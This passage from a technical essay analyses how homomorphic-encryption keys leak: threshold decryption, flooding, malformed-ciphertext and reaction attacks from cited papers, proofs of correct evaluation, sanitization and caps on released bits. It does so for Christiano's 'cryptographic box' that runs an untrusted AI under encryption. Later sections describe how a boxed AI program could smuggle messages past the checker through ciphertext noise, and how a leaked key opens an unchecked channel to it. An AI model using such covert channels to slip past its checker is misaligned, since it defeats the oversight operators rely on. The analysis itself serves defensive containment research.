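That conclusion is too strong for some applications. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2026) studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own data and average their updates after every round. The paper finds that threshold CKKS can produce smaller ciphertexts than threshold BFV for this averaging, even with the full noise. A CKKS user can preserve precision by choosing a larger scaling factor Δ, which makes the message larger relative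 to the added noise but requires more modulus bits. BFV also needs extra modulus bits for the same noise, so CKKS is not at a particular disadvantage. This approach works because averaging requires no multiplication of ciphertexts, and the result does not show that a deep CKKS computation could tolerate the same noise.

The larger modulus still makes every message longer. According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, by the same three researchers, the noise can easily double the amount of data sent at 128-bit security. The values also no longer fit in a normal machine word, which complicates the software.

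Their newer protocol avoids this by cancelling the ciphertext noise instead of hiding it. Each client encrypts its update under its own secret key, so it knows what noise it used. The noise in an average is the average of the clients' noises, so the clients can remove it during decryption. The fresh noise they add can then be as small as ordinary encryption noise. The security proof covers an attacker who controls the server and all but one of the clients.

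The protocol can compute only averages and other weighted sums, and it assumes that clients and server follow their instructions exactly. Its security guarantee uses the application-aware model of Alexandru and colleagues, so it does not cover a server that adds up copies of one ciphertext. Hospitals that know each other and have signed an agreement may be able to accept this, but operators of a box who do not trust one another would find it harder.

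### Noah's Ark and wrong results

TFHE's usual parameters are too small to allow large noise in the partial decryptions. *Noah's Ark* (Dahl, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) solves this by switching to larger parameters just before decryption. The evaluator computes with the usual parameters, then uses a special bootstrapping to move the result to a larger modulus and reduce its noise. The key holders can then add enough noise, and only the ciphertexts to be decrypted need this extra computation.

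This hides the noise in the final ciphertext, but not an earlier bootstrapping failure. The switch to larger parameters preserves the wrong bit, so all the key holders see a wrong result when they decrypt. The modulus-switch attack requires such a result. Cheon and colleagues reported that their attacks extend to threshold versions of exact schemes if failures are similarly frequent.

The failure probability of the underlying computation therefore limits the security of the whole system. By the earlier calculation for the attack with AND and OR gates, a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ allows at most about 41 bits of security, 2⁻⁶⁴ about 65 bits, and 2⁻¹²⁸ about 129 bits. Adding more noise to the partial decryptions does not change these figures.

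Checri and colleagues give a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ for threshold BFV. If the ciphertext stays within its noise budget, these failures come almost entirely from the noise that the key holders add, so they reveal practically nothing about the ciphertext or the key.

### Removing the noise before anyone sees it

Hu, Liang and colleagues, in *Ajax*, avoid large noise by having the key holders remove the ciphertext noise jointly while it is still in shares. In the example above, the three people start with shares of 403:

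1. The first key holder computes 577 − 694, which is 883 modulo 1000. The other two take −393 and −87, or 607 and 913. These shares add up to 403.
2. Each reduces their share modulo 100, which gives 83, 7 and 13. These add up to 3 modulo 100, so the key holders now have shares of the noise.
3. They have prepared shares of a random number that none of them knows, say 41. They add these to the shares of the noise and reveal only the sum, 44.
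4. They subtract their shares of 41 from 44, this time modulo 1000, and obtain shares of 3 modulo 1000. Subtracting these from the shares of 403 leaves shares of 400, which they reveal.

The participants learn 44 and 400, but they can't work out from either number that the noise was 3. The random number lies between −50 and 49. If it had been 48, the sum of 51 would have wrapped around to −49 and the final message would have been 5. The chance of wrapping around is the size of the noise divided by Δ, or 3 percent here, so Δ still has to be much larger than the noise.

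In a test with three key holders, two of whom decrypted, the protocol took 0.9 milliseconds per ciphertext on a fast local network, averaged over a batch of 20,000. With 21 key holders and 11 decrypting, it took 4.4 milliseconds. On a slower network, the times rose to 5.4 and 42.4 milliseconds, because the participants have to exchange messages twice instead of once. They also have to prepare random numbers in advance.

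Hu and colleagues put the statistical security of their implementation at about 30 bits, compared with roughly 40 for Noah's Ark. Their main version also assumes that every participant follows the protocol, while Noah's Ark tolerates cheating by fewer than a third of them. Neither method can correct an earlier bootstrapping failure.

### Outputs that the group decides not to open

Suppose decrypting an output requires three of five key holders. One holder is dishonest, and another sends a partial decryption before the group decides not to decrypt the output. The dishonest holder can compute a second partial decryption itself, so it has two of the three needed to reveal an output that should stay secret.

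In *Tulva*, Cini, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) found no earlier security definition for threshold homomorphic encryption that covered this case. Many definitions assume that the attacker already controls t − 1 key holders. One more partial decryption would then reveal the message, so these definitions don't let the attacker request one for a secret message. In *Tulva*, the attacker may control fewer key holders and request many partial decryptions of secret messages, as long as it has fewer than t for each message.

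Tulva leaves the homomorphic scheme almost unchanged. Its public key includes an encryption of the scheme's secret key under a second key, and only the second key is divided among the participants. To decrypt a result, anyone can convert it into a ciphertext under the second key, and the participants then compute partial decryptions of that ciphertext. Each ciphertext also carries a random tag, which adds fresh randomness during the conversion. The security proof uses this randomness to handle the many related ciphertexts that an evaluator can make from one ciphertext.

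With 512 key holders, any 16 of whom can decrypt, the public conversion takes 0.5 seconds on a large server. A partial decryption then takes 3.7 milliseconds, and combining 16 of them takes 0.5 milliseconds. The key holders do not have to be online at the same time or know in advance who will take part.

The security proof assumes only the hardness of LWE, but it requires very large noise in the partial decryptions and a reliable bound on the noise in every honestly computed ciphertext. The proof does not directly cover CKKS.

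Tulva also needs a trusted dealer to create the keys and distribute the shares. For a box, one person could therefore open every output at the start, and the others would have to trust that person to destroy the original key. Cini and colleagues say that the participants could in principle generate the keys jointly with general multi-party computation, but leave an efficient method to future work. Ajax includes joint key generation for its own scheme. This key generation assumes that a majority is honest and that everyone follows the protocol. On the local network, it took 17.6 seconds with three participants and 91.9 seconds with 21.

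## Altered ciphertexts and reports of failed decryption

In the attacks described so far, the key holder decrypted only ciphertexts that came from honest encryption and evaluation, as the IND-CPA-D game requires. Outside the game, the key holder cannot tell from a pair (a, b) how the evaluator produced it. An evaluator that makes up its own pairs can recover the key with far less work. In Christiano's box, the evaluator also runs the arbiter, so a dishonest evaluator could skip the check and send any ciphertext.

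### One malformed ciphertext

The first example's values serve again here: q = 1000, Δ = 100 and the key (2, 5). If the evaluator sends a = (900, 0) and b = 0, decryption computes 0 − 900 · 2, which is 200 modulo 1000, divides by 100 and returns 2, the first entry of the key. With a = (0, 900), it returns 5. Since 900 is −Δ modulo 1000, each ciphertext puts one entry of the key where the message should be, with no noise to hide it.

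In BFV, an evaluator can recover the whole key from the decryption of a single altered ciphertext. The evaluator sets b to 0 and a to the constant polynomial −Δ. Decryption then computes Δ·s and rounds it to s, so each coefficient of the message holds one coefficient of the key. Peng (2019), in *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption*, ran this attack on his own implementation of BFV, using parameters recommended for Microsoft's SEAL, and recovered all 1,024 key coefficients from one decryption.

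Refusing ciphertexts with b = 0 does not protect the key holder, because the evaluator can add the malformed pair to an ordinary encryption of 0. The sum looks like any other ciphertext and still decrypts to s.

### Decrypting the evaluation key

The evaluator may not have to construct a ciphertext, because a scheme with bootstrapping publishes an encryption of the secret key. The evaluator can send this to the key holder as if it were a result. The encryption of s² used for multiplication is nearly as useful. For the key (2, 5), it contains the products 4, 10 and 25, which determine the key up to its sign.

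*On the IND-CCA1 Security of FHE Schemes* (2022) explains why bootstrapping rules out IND-CCA1 security. In the IND-CCA1 game, the attacker can request decryptions of any ciphertexts, but only before it receives the challenge. It can request the decryption of the key material published for bootstrapping, then use the result to read the challenge. In the stronger IND-CCA2 game, the attacker can also request decryptions after receiving the challenge, and every homomorphic scheme fails. The attacker adds an encryption of 1 to the challenge ciphertext, requests the decryption of the sum, and subtracts 1 to recover the challenge plaintext.

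Schemes that publish no encrypted key material are also vulnerable. The same survey gives a key-recovery attack on every known scheme without bootstrapping. Nobody has proved that IND-CCA1 security is impossible for homomorphic encryption. Cryptographers have proposed general constructions that would achieve it, but as of 2022 nobody had turned one into a concrete scheme.

### When the client asks for a rerun

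A client who never shows anyone a decrypted value may still reveal whether the value made sense. In Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues' *vr2FHE*, a client queries an encrypted database and receives an encrypted count of the matching rows along with the result. If the count is wrong, the client asks the server to run the query again. A client who pays only for correct results has another reason to ask. The server can answer the query honestly, alter only the encrypted count, and see whether the client asks for a rerun. Attacks that use such responses are called reaction attacks.

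Peng describes another case, in which a messaging app checks which of a user's contacts have accounts. The user sends encrypted phone numbers, and for each one the server computes a value that is 0 if the number is registered. If the user then adds that contact, the server learns that the value was 0.

Suppose Δ = 100 and the key consists of bits. To learn bit sᵢ, the server sends a ciphertext in which b is 30 and the vector a has −30 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Decryption computes 30 + 30sᵢ before rounding. If sᵢ is 0, the value is 30, which rounds to the message 0, and the user adds the contact. If sᵢ is 1, the value is 60, which rounds to the message 1, and the user does nothing. Peng's version for BFV also reveals one key bit per query.

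Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Full Key Recovery Attack on TFHE and FHEW*, used the client's complaints to find the noise instead. The server adds a known number to b and observes whether the result still decrypts correctly. Suppose the noise is 3 and decryption fails once the total reaches 50:

| Server adds | Total noise | Client's response | Remaining range for the noise |
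|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53 | Complains | 0 to 49 |
| 25 | 28 | Accepts | 0 to 24 |
| 38 | 41 | Accepts | 0 to 11 |
| 44 | 47 | Accepts | 0 to 5 |
| 47 | 50 | Complains | 3 to 5 |
| 46 | 49 | Accepts | 3 |

The server can add any number directly, unlike the attacker in the threshold search by Checri and colleagues, so the first response reveals the sign. Bootstrapping does not prevent this, because the server alters the ciphertext after bootstrapping.

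The attack took 8 queries per noise value for FHEW and 23 for TFHE. Chaturvedi and colleagues reduced these numbers by using the time that each gate took to compute. The complete attacks required:

| Library | Entries in the key | Ciphertexts whose noise they found | Queries to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFHE, without bootstrapping | 630 | 739 | 19,838 |
| TFHE, with bootstrapping | 630 | 930 | 29,200 |
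| FHEW | 500 | 766 | 7,565 |

These figures come from the paper's January 2023 revision. The abstract of the first version, as it appears in a November 2022 IACR news item, gives 31,948, 21,273 and 9,073 queries for the same three cases.

Few clients would tolerate thousands of failed results. *vr2FHE* presents a second attack that needs only one response per key bit. The server changes an entry of a instead of b. If the corresponding key bit is 0, decryption multiplies the change by 0 and the client notices nothing. If the bit is 1, decryption fails. A 630-bit TFHE key therefore takes 630 queries, only about half of which produce a wrong result.

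### A range check that reveals a CKKS key

CKKS has no rounding threshold beyond which a result becomes wrong, so these attacks do not carry over directly. But a client may check that the decrypted numbers are in a plausible range. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, October 2026) showed that this check is enough to recover the key.

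Suppose the client accepts a result only if every number in it is between −1 and 1. The key has N coefficients, each −1, 0 or 1.

1. The server takes the public key (a, b), which is an encryption of 0, and subtracts Δ from a. The new pair decrypts to Δ·s plus a little noise, so it is an encryption of the secret key.
2. The server applies the coefficient-to-slot transform, a public operation used in CKKS bootstrapping. This moves each key coefficient into a slot of its own, where the client's check will see it.
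3. The server multiplies the slot it wants to test by 4 and all the others by 0. It also adds a fresh encryption of 0, so that no two queries look alike.
4. The client decrypts the result. If the coefficient is 0, every slot is close to 0 and the client accepts. If it is 1 or −1, one slot contains about 4 or −4 and the client rejects.
5. For each nonzero coefficient, the server sends a second query with 4 subtracted from the slot. The slot then contains 0 if the coefficient is 1, and −8 if it is −1.

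The attack takes N queries to find the nonzero coefficients and one more to find the sign of each, so it needs at most 2N queries. Any method that relies only on the client's yes-or-no responses needs at least 1.585N queries in the worst case, because there are 3ᴺ possible keys and T responses can distinguish at most 2ᵀ of them.

Some CKKS systems use sparse keys, in which only h of the N coefficients are nonzero. The server can then test many slots at once and search only the groups that the client rejects, which takes on the order of h·log(N/h) queries. Once the server knows where the nonzero coefficients are, it can use lattice reduction to calculate their signs from the public key.

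Bian and colleagues tested both versions on Lattigo and recovered the correct key in every run:

| Key | N | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,096 | 6,832 |
| Ordinary | 65,536 | 109,232 |
| Sparse, h = 128 | 65,536 | 1,801 |

The first attack took 30 seconds and the second took 142 minutes. Calculating the signs for h = 128 took about 25 minutes. The tests used a program that applied the range check as the client, so they did not measure how many deployed services expose such a response. The server also needs the public keys for the coefficient-to-slot transform. Systems that bootstrap usually publish them, but simpler CKKS applications may not.

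Noise flooding does not prevent this attack, because it hides errors far smaller than the message, and here the client has to distinguish 0 from 4. Noise large enough to hide that difference would also push honest results out of range. Bian and colleagues recommend giving the server the same response whether or not the check succeeds or, if that isn't possible, limiting and monitoring rejections for each key. With an ordinary key, the client would reject about 60 percent of the attack's queries, which should be easy to notice.

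The paper also cites Walter's observation that learning whether ciphertexts decrypt properly is devastating for any LWE-based encryption. A reaction attack on CKKS is therefore unsurprising. The paper's contribution is making the attack work on an approximate scheme with close to the minimum number of queries.

### A server that can decrypt only one kind of result

Sometimes the server needs to read the result. An email provider that runs a spam filter on encrypted messages must know which to quarantine, and asking the client to decrypt every verdict would be slow. In 2013, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to let a server decrypt the output of one agreed function and nothing else. The client puts the secret key and the decryption algorithm into a garbled circuit, a scrambled program that the server can run without seeing its contents. This resembles the restricted key that Christiano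 wanted for his box.

In *IND-CPAC*, Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced IND-CPA-C, a security notion for this arrangement. The C stands for conditional decryption. The attacker can encrypt messages, evaluate functions, and decrypt results of f, including results it has altered. It loses access to decryption before it receives the challenge. The game's decryption oracle returns a value if it is a possible output of f. A spam filter can output either 0 or 1, so an altered verdict still passes this test.

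The server can therefore search for the noise as before, but no longer needs a client to report failed decryptions. It decrypts the original result once to learn the correct value, then adds different numbers to b and decrypts each altered version. In a test on TFHE with a 630-bit key, Chaturvedi and colleagues found the noise in 1,112 ciphertexts with 35,792 decryptions and recovered the key in about 15 minutes.

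The proposed fix requires the server to attach a SNARK, a short proof that it computed the result correctly. The garbled circuit checks the proof and decrypts the result only if the proof is valid. Because both steps happen inside the circuit, the server cannot check one ciphertext and decrypt another.

The circuit also needs a way to identify the inputs the client sent. As written, the definition requires only a proof that some permitted function produces the result from the listed input ciphertexts. A server could list a malformed ciphertext as the input, apply a function that returns it unchanged, and give a valid proof of this. Tying the proof to the client's own ciphertexts and to f would prevent this. Existing proofs also grow with the computation and would make the garbled circuit very large, a problem Chaturvedi and colleagues leave to future work.

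### Proofs of correct evaluation

Homomorphic encryption with a proof that the evaluator followed instructions is called verifiable homomorphic encryption. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, compare three approaches:

| Approach | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication codes | The client attaches secret tags to its data, and the evaluator computes on the tags too | The evaluator cannot contribute data of its own, because only the client can make tags |
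| Zero-knowledge proofs | The evaluator proves mathematically that it ran the computation | Rounding and changes of modulus are hard to express in the proof |
| Trusted hardware | The processor certifies which program it ran | Memory is limited, and the client has to trust the manufacturer |

A sound proof tied to the right inputs rules out malformed ciphertexts, altered results, and evaluation keys presented as results. The key holder should check the proof before decrypting, so that a refusal depends only on the proof and the ciphertext. The evaluator already has both, so the refusal reveals nothing about the key. Some authentication codes are encrypted together with the message, so the key holder can check them only after decrypting. A refusal may then depend on the key, as in a reaction attack.

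*vr2FHE* objects that someone could corrupt every result in transit, so that no proof is ever valid and the client never gets an answer. It lets the client repair some damaged results instead of asking for a rerun. This addresses a real availability problem, but not a threat to the key, because a client who checks the proof first does not expose the key by rejecting a corrupted result.

The main obstacle is still the amount of computation that proofs require. Viand and colleagues found in 2023 that the proof systems designed for homomorphic encryption could not handle the most efficient schemes, while general-purpose ones needed far more computation because they had to emulate the schemes' polynomial arithmetic. Researchers have since produced proofs for TFHE bootstrapping and for the key and modulus switches in other schemes, according to *IND-CPAC*. In October 2026, Bian and colleagues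 still considered the loss of efficiency too great for most practical systems. The interpreter considered earlier would need a proof covering about a billion bootstrappings in every round.

A proof of correct evaluation would not stop an IND-CPA-D attack, even if it were perfect and added no overhead, because the evaluator in that game computes correctly. An evaluator that doubles an encryption of zero 44 times can prove that it did so. In the simplest attack on CKKS, the evaluator returns a ciphertext unchanged, which is trivial to prove.

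A proof is more useful if the key holder has fixed the circuit and its inputs in advance. The evaluator then cannot substitute 44 doublings for the declared computation, a restriction that the application-aware model of Alexandru and colleagues requires but does not enforce. The declared computation still needs a reliable noise bound and, in CKKS, enough flooding.

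## What a program inside the encryption can and cannot learn about the key

In every attack so far, the attacker was outside the encryption and had some of the ciphertexts. In a cryptographic box, the untrusted party is the program running inside the encryption. Like the attacker in the IND-CPA-D game, the program can influence the computation, but it does not handle the ciphertexts that carry its data.

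Li and Micciancio and the later attack papers analyze what an outsider can learn about the key. What a program inside the encryption can learn has to be deduced from the definitions of the schemes. These deductions have not had the scrutiny that a published theorem gets, so readers need to know which steps are deductions and which come from a source.

### What each attack needs

| Attack | Ciphertext numbers | What the key holder gives away | Correct answer |
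|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction (CKKS) | (a, b) of the result | The released value, including its noise | Not needed |
| Repeated addition (BFV, BGV) | (a, b) of an encryption of 0 | A wrong result | Needed |
| Threshold search (BFV, BGV, TFHE without bootstrapping) | (a, b) of many encryptions of 0 | Whether each result is wrong | Needed |
| Bootstrapping failures (TFHE, FHEW) | Rounding errors, calculated from (a, b) | Which results are wrong, and in which direction | Needed |
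| Reaction attacks | A ciphertext that the evaluator has altered | Acceptance or refusal | Not needed |

Every attack needs the numbers in the ciphertext, because the secret key s enters a ciphertext only through the product a·s. An attacker who doesn't know the value of a cannot write an equation for s, even with perfect knowledge of the message and the noise.

### One round, seen from inside

In the first example, the evaluator stores the ciphertext ((417, 268), 577) in a memory cell. The program reads that cell as 4. It can add 4 to another value or compare the two, but none of its instructions returns 417.

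If a scheme is exact and makes no errors, a program running inside the encryption goes through the same states and produces the same outputs as it would on an ordinary computer with the same inputs and no encryption or key. Nothing the program computes can therefore depend on the key. This follows from the definition of correctness and holds for any program, however capable. For the interpreter considered earlier, which bootstraps after every gate, the encrypted and unencrypted runs differ with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁸.

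If errors do occur, the program may notice them, for instance by computing a bit in two different ways and comparing the results. But without the rounding errors that an outsider can calculate, all positions in the key look alike. The failure rate depends on the key only through h, the number of ones. For a key of 722 random bits, about half of them ones, knowing h exactly would still leave about 2⁷¹⁷ of the 2⁷²² possible keys, and estimating h that precisely would take hundreds of failures. (This calculation assumes that the entries of a are independent and uniformly random, and it ignores the smaller noise from the other steps.)

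The program can sometimes compute its own noise too. In CKKS, the noise is part of every value the program works with, so subtracting the exact answer leaves only the noise. In BFV without a noise limit, repeated addition moves the noise into the message, where the program can use it like any other number. In the example, the program would obtain 3.

An outsider who had the ciphertext as well as the message and the noise could write an exact equation for the key. The program has the message and the noise but none of the ciphertext numbers, and it cannot work them out from the unrounded value. For example, the unrounded value 403 fits the key (2, 5) with the ciphertext ((417, 268), 577) and the key (7, 1) with ((417, 268), 590). For any key and any a, exactly one b gives 403, so the value alone does not rule out any key.

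### When results come back as input

If the reader copies each released result into the program's next input, a program running in an exact scheme without errors gets back a number it had already computed. The comparison with an ordinary computer still applies in every round, as long as the people who write the inputs know nothing about the ciphertexts or the key.

In CKKS, the program also gets the noise back. If it knows the exact answer and the key holder adds no flooding noise, it can recover the noise to the full precision of the release.

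| | Program, one round | Program that gets results back | Outsider with results and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Released value | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes | If the outsider knows the inputs and the program |
| Noise in an unprotected CKKS result | Approximately | Yes | If the outsider knows the correct answer |

Running more rounds doesn't give the program the ciphertext numbers it lacks. With a key of two entries, each round adds one relation between the key and the ciphertext, but also three new unknowns, the ciphertext numbers a₁, a₂ and b. After a thousand rounds, the program has a thousand relations and three thousand unknowns besides the key. Adapting its computations to earlier results doesn't reveal any of the ciphertext numbers either. The program does accumulate a list of noise values, so the remaining question is whether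 noise alone reveals anything about the key.

### What the noise alone shows

If the sender encrypts with the secret key, the noise in a fresh ciphertext is chosen at random, independently of s, so it reveals nothing about s. In public-key encryption, the noise is u·e − s·e₀ + e₁, which contains the key. The sender draws new values of u, e₀ and e₁ for each encryption, but s and the key-generation error e stay the same for as long as the key is used. Rescaling, the CKKS operation that divides a ciphertext and rounds it, adds another noise term, a small rounding error multiplied by s.

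The noise depends on the key, but in a limited way. For the key (2, 5), the term s·e₀ is 2x + 5y, where x and y are fresh errors. If both are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3, the term has a standard deviation of 3√29, or about 16. For the key (1, 1), it would be about 4. A program with many noise values could therefore estimate how long the key vector is. It could not distinguish (2, 5) from (5, 2), (−2, 5) or the five other whole-number keys of the same length, because all eight produce the same noise distribution.

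Real CKKS keys normally contain only −1, 0 and 1, so the length gives the number of nonzero entries. Some systems fix that number publicly, so the program learns nothing new from the length.

The polynomial version reveals somewhat more. All N coefficients of one noise polynomial depend on the same s, so they are correlated in a way that depends on how the entries of s are arranged. But multiplying s by X leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged, because a random e₀ with symmetric, independent coefficients has the same distribution after multiplication by X. For N = 2, the program therefore cannot use the noise in fresh ciphertexts to tell apart the keys 5 + 11X, −11 + 5X, −5 − 11X and 11 − 5X. For N = 2¹⁶, there are normally 131,072 such keys, so the program is left with at least that many candidates however many noise values it has.

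This figure is only a lower limit. It is small by cryptographic standards, and the argument doesn't establish whether a program could get close to it. The key-recovery attacks on CKKS described earlier all use the ciphertext, so they don't show whether it could either. We can conclude that a program cannot set up the known attacks from noise alone, but this does not prove that unprotected CKKS noise is harmless.

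### How ciphertexts could reach the program

The argument assumes that the program never receives ciphertexts or evaluation keys as data. It could receive them in two ways, which have different effects.

The evaluator could encrypt the numbers 417, 268 and 577 as ordinary input and pass them to the program, which would then read them and could form the same equation as an outsider. If the evaluator instead placed the ciphertext itself in the program's memory, the program would read 4, the message inside it.

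The second case is harmless for an ordinary ciphertext, but a bootstrapping key is an encryption of the secret key, so placing one in a memory cell would give the program the secret key directly, without any noise or released result. An evaluator outside the encryption would similarly learn the secret key by sending the evaluation key for decryption. The secret key is present under the encryption during every bootstrapping, but the program doesn't get it because bootstrapping is part of the evaluator's fixed procedure and returns only the refreshed message. An interpreter must therefore keep evaluation keys out of any memory that the program can address.

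The program could also receive its own ciphertexts by accident. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the operators give the AI whatever information about the world it wants. If this includes logs or disk images from the machine that runs it, the program may find its ciphertexts there. If evaluation uses no fresh randomness, the input ciphertexts would be enough, because the program could in principle recompute the later ones from them, as an outsider can. This would be extremely slow for a long computation, since the program would be simulating encrypted evaluation while running under encryption itself.

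A commenter on Christiano's post asked about a milder case, in which the AI knows its own public key. The commenter suggested that the AI could send signals through the ciphertexts by encrypting random messages until it found one whose ciphertext looked meaningful. Christiano replied that encryption is randomized, so an AI that doesn't know the random numbers cannot predict what the actual ciphertexts will look like.

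Whether the program has the public key also matters for key recovery. In an exact scheme without errors, giving it the public key does no harm, since IND-CPA security already assumes the attacker has it. In CKKS, the public key supplies the equation b = a·s + e, with the same e and s that appear in the noise of every fresh ciphertext. A program with the public key and many noise values therefore has two sources of information about both unknowns, and the counting argument above no longer applies. With enough flooding, the theorem of Li and colleagues covers this case, because their attacker also has the public key.

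### An outsider with results and the transcript

People can also combine the two halves outside the encryption if the evaluator sees the results or a reader gets a copy of the transcript.

Withholding results from the evaluator does not make every protocol private. Akavia and Vald (2021), in *On the Privacy of Protocols based on CPA-Secure Homomorphic Encryption*, present an attack that recovers the encrypted inputs in a wide family of protocols based on IND-CPA secure encryption. The attack targets the data, not the key, but in a box the program is part of the encrypted data.

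In unprotected CKKS, the outsider needs no help from the program, since any result will do. With an exact scheme, the outsider supplies the ciphertext but needs wrong results, which the program may be able to cause by repeatedly doubling a value inside the declared circuit.

A proof of IND-CPA-D security covers this kind of cooperation. The attacker in that game can choose the program's code and every input, and sees all the ciphertexts. If no such attacker can win, an outsider learns nothing from the released results beyond the messages they contain, even if the program is written to help. This is also a deduction, and it depends on the same conditions as the proof. The noise bound must hold for everything the interpreter allows, and the evaluation key must not be among the program's inputs. The game itself rules out such an input, since its evaluation requests can use only ciphertexts from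 the table.

### Who gains from the key

Having the key would not let the program escape the encryption. The program can already read its own memory, and it has no other ciphertexts to decrypt. It could include the key in an output, but that output would still have to pass the checker, and the key would be useful only to someone who has ciphertexts.

Anyone who has both the transcript and the key can read the encrypted code, every state of the program's memory, the inputs that people supplied, and every output that the checker rejected. This includes data from rounds that ended before the key leaked. They can also copy the decrypted program and run it on an ordinary computer, without the checker or the limit on steps.

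Christiano's isolation argument fails at the same point, because it holds only while the key stays secret. The ciphertexts in the evaluator's memory look random without the key, but anyone who has it can read whatever the program writes there. If that person also controls the evaluator, they can encrypt replies with the public key and insert them into the program's input, creating a two-way channel that the checker doesn't see. The program doesn't need to know that the key has leaked for this to work, although a program that expected a leak could leave messages in its memory in advance.

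An ordinary employee with access to the logs and results is therefore a greater danger to the key than the program is. If the key is lost, the harm depends on the program, because the employee can then read its unchecked states.

### Noise as a message to the key holder

The honest key holder can also receive more than the checker approved, because the noise around the message depends on what the program did. In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano wrote that the AI has "no control over the message other than what it will decrypt to." That is true only of the message after rounding.

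Let Δ = 100, and suppose a program multiplies two values with noise 3 and 5. If it computes 2 × 4, the unrounded result is 203 × 405 / 100, or about 822. If it computes 8 × 1, the unrounded result is 803 × 105 / 100, or about 843. Both round to 8 after division by Δ. A key holder who looks at the unrounded result sees noise of about 22 or 43, and can guess which product the program computed.

A program in a box could use this to send something past the checker, which examines only the rounded message. It would not need to see a ciphertext, only to know that larger factors produce more noise. The channel is narrow and unreliable, and with an exact scheme it reaches only someone who inspects values that the software normally discards. In unprotected CKKS, every reader receives the noise along with the result. (The use of noise as a way around the checker is a deduction from the noise formula.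 The works on noise cited here have other applications in mind.)

A result's ciphertext can also reveal how it was computed, even to someone without the key. If the evaluator only adds two ciphertexts entry by entry, anyone with the input ciphertexts can find which two add up to the result.

### Circuit privacy and sanitization

Cryptographers know this problem from a setting where a company runs its private model on a customer's encrypted data. The customer holds the key and should learn the answer but not the model. *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation* (Hwang, 2025) explains that homomorphic encryption protects the customer's data from the company but doesn't by itself protect the company's circuit (here, the model) from the customer.

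The missing property is called circuit privacy. Its statistical form, as Döttling and Dujmovic describe it, requires that an evaluated ciphertext leak no information about how the result was obtained. A stronger, malicious form requires this even for dishonestly generated keys and ciphertexts. IND-CPA-D does not include circuit privacy. Li and Micciancio point out that the function in an evaluation request in their game is the same for both values of the secret bit, so the game never tests whether a ciphertext hides the function. They cover circuit privacy in an extended definition.

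In a box, the circuit is a public interpreter, but the program's path through it needs to be hidden. Ciphertext sanitization is suitable because it does not distinguish between circuit and data. It turns a ciphertext into another encryption of the same message, and two sanitized ciphertexts of the same message are practically indistinguishable even to someone with the secret key. The program therefore cannot send a message through the noise. Sanitization protects the evaluator from a curious key holder in the company's case, but here it protects the key holder from the program. The form for honestly generated keys should therefore be enough if the key holder is honest and bootstrapping refreshes every input.

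The simplest method is again flooding, now done under encryption. The evaluator adds an encryption of 0 whose noise is far larger than any the computation could produce. In the example, the two noise values differ by 21. If the evaluator adds a random whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 to the noise, the two distributions differ by 21/2,001, or about 1 percent. Reducing this to one in a trillion would require a range of about ±10 trillion, and Δ would have to be larger still for the message to decrypt correctly.

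According to Hwang, Ducas and Stehlé introduced sanitization in 2016. One established approach uses repeated bootstrapping instead of a single large flood. The evaluator bootstraps the ciphertext, adds an encryption of 0 with moderate noise, and repeats both steps. Suppose each cycle brings any two encryptions of the same message to within 1 percent of each other. After the first cycle, one can treat the two ciphertexts as identical with probability 99 percent, and identical ciphertexts stay identical. The second cycle makes 99 percent of the remaining cases identical, so the difference is 1 in 10,000 after two cycles and one in a trillion after six. Each bootstrapping removes the added noise, so the noise never has to exceed what a single cycle adds. The method requires extra bootstrappings, whose failure probability must also be negligible, since an error would change the message.

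Later methods avoid much of this overhead. *FHE Circuit Privacy Almost For Free* (Bourse, Del Pino and colleagues, 2016) proves that a variant of GSW, another LWE-based scheme, has circuit privacy without bootstrapping or extremely large noise. The result covers shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size. For TFHE, Hwang considers the earlier sanitization methods highly impractical and proposes adding one light randomization step before an ordinary bootstrapping and another after it.

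*Error-Simulatable Sanitization for TFHE and Applications* (Smart and Walter, 2025) showed that an existing randomized form of TFHE bootstrapping sanitizes ciphertexts and leaves an error that can be simulated, so it can also be used in threshold decryption. The same bootstrapping gives TFHE funcCPA security with essentially no extra overhead, which matters for a box whose operators feed results back to the program.

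The subtraction attack still recovers the key of an unprotected CKKS system after sanitization, even though the noise no longer depends on the program. Flooding the released value hides the noise from the reader, but a key holder can still look at the value before adding the flood. Operators who want to protect the key from outsiders and also keep the program from signalling to the key holder need both sanitization and flooding.

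## Release rules that limit key leakage over many rounds

If a box runs for 1,000 rounds, the key holder has 1,000 occasions to release something that depends on the key. Flooding, sanitization and low failure rates make each release safer, but they all depend on noise estimates that may be wrong. Rules about how much the key holder releases, when, in what form and to whom can still limit the damage if an estimate is wrong.

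### A cap on released bits

Suppose the key holder releases B bits in total. An attacker who doesn't have those bits can guess them, which limits how much they can help:

1. Attacker A recovers the key with probability p, using the public material, the ciphertexts and the B released bits.
2. Attacker G has only the public material. It encrypts the inputs and runs the evaluation itself, and it runs A on the ciphertexts. Whenever A expects a released bit, G flips a coin and supplies the outcome.
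3. With probability 2⁻ᴮ, every coin flip matches the bit that the key holder would have released. A then sees exactly what it would see in a real attack.

G therefore finds the key with probability at least p/2ᴮ. If every attacker who lacks the released bits finds the key with probability at most ε, then p is at most 2ᴮ·ε.

Hazay, López-Alt and colleagues use this argument in *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* to explain why essentially all cryptographic schemes already tolerate a little leakage. Their attacker can request any function of the secret key and choose each request after seeing the previous answers, but the total length of the answers is limited. The bound therefore covers every attack described so far, including those with malformed ciphertexts, and it doesn't require an estimate of the noise.

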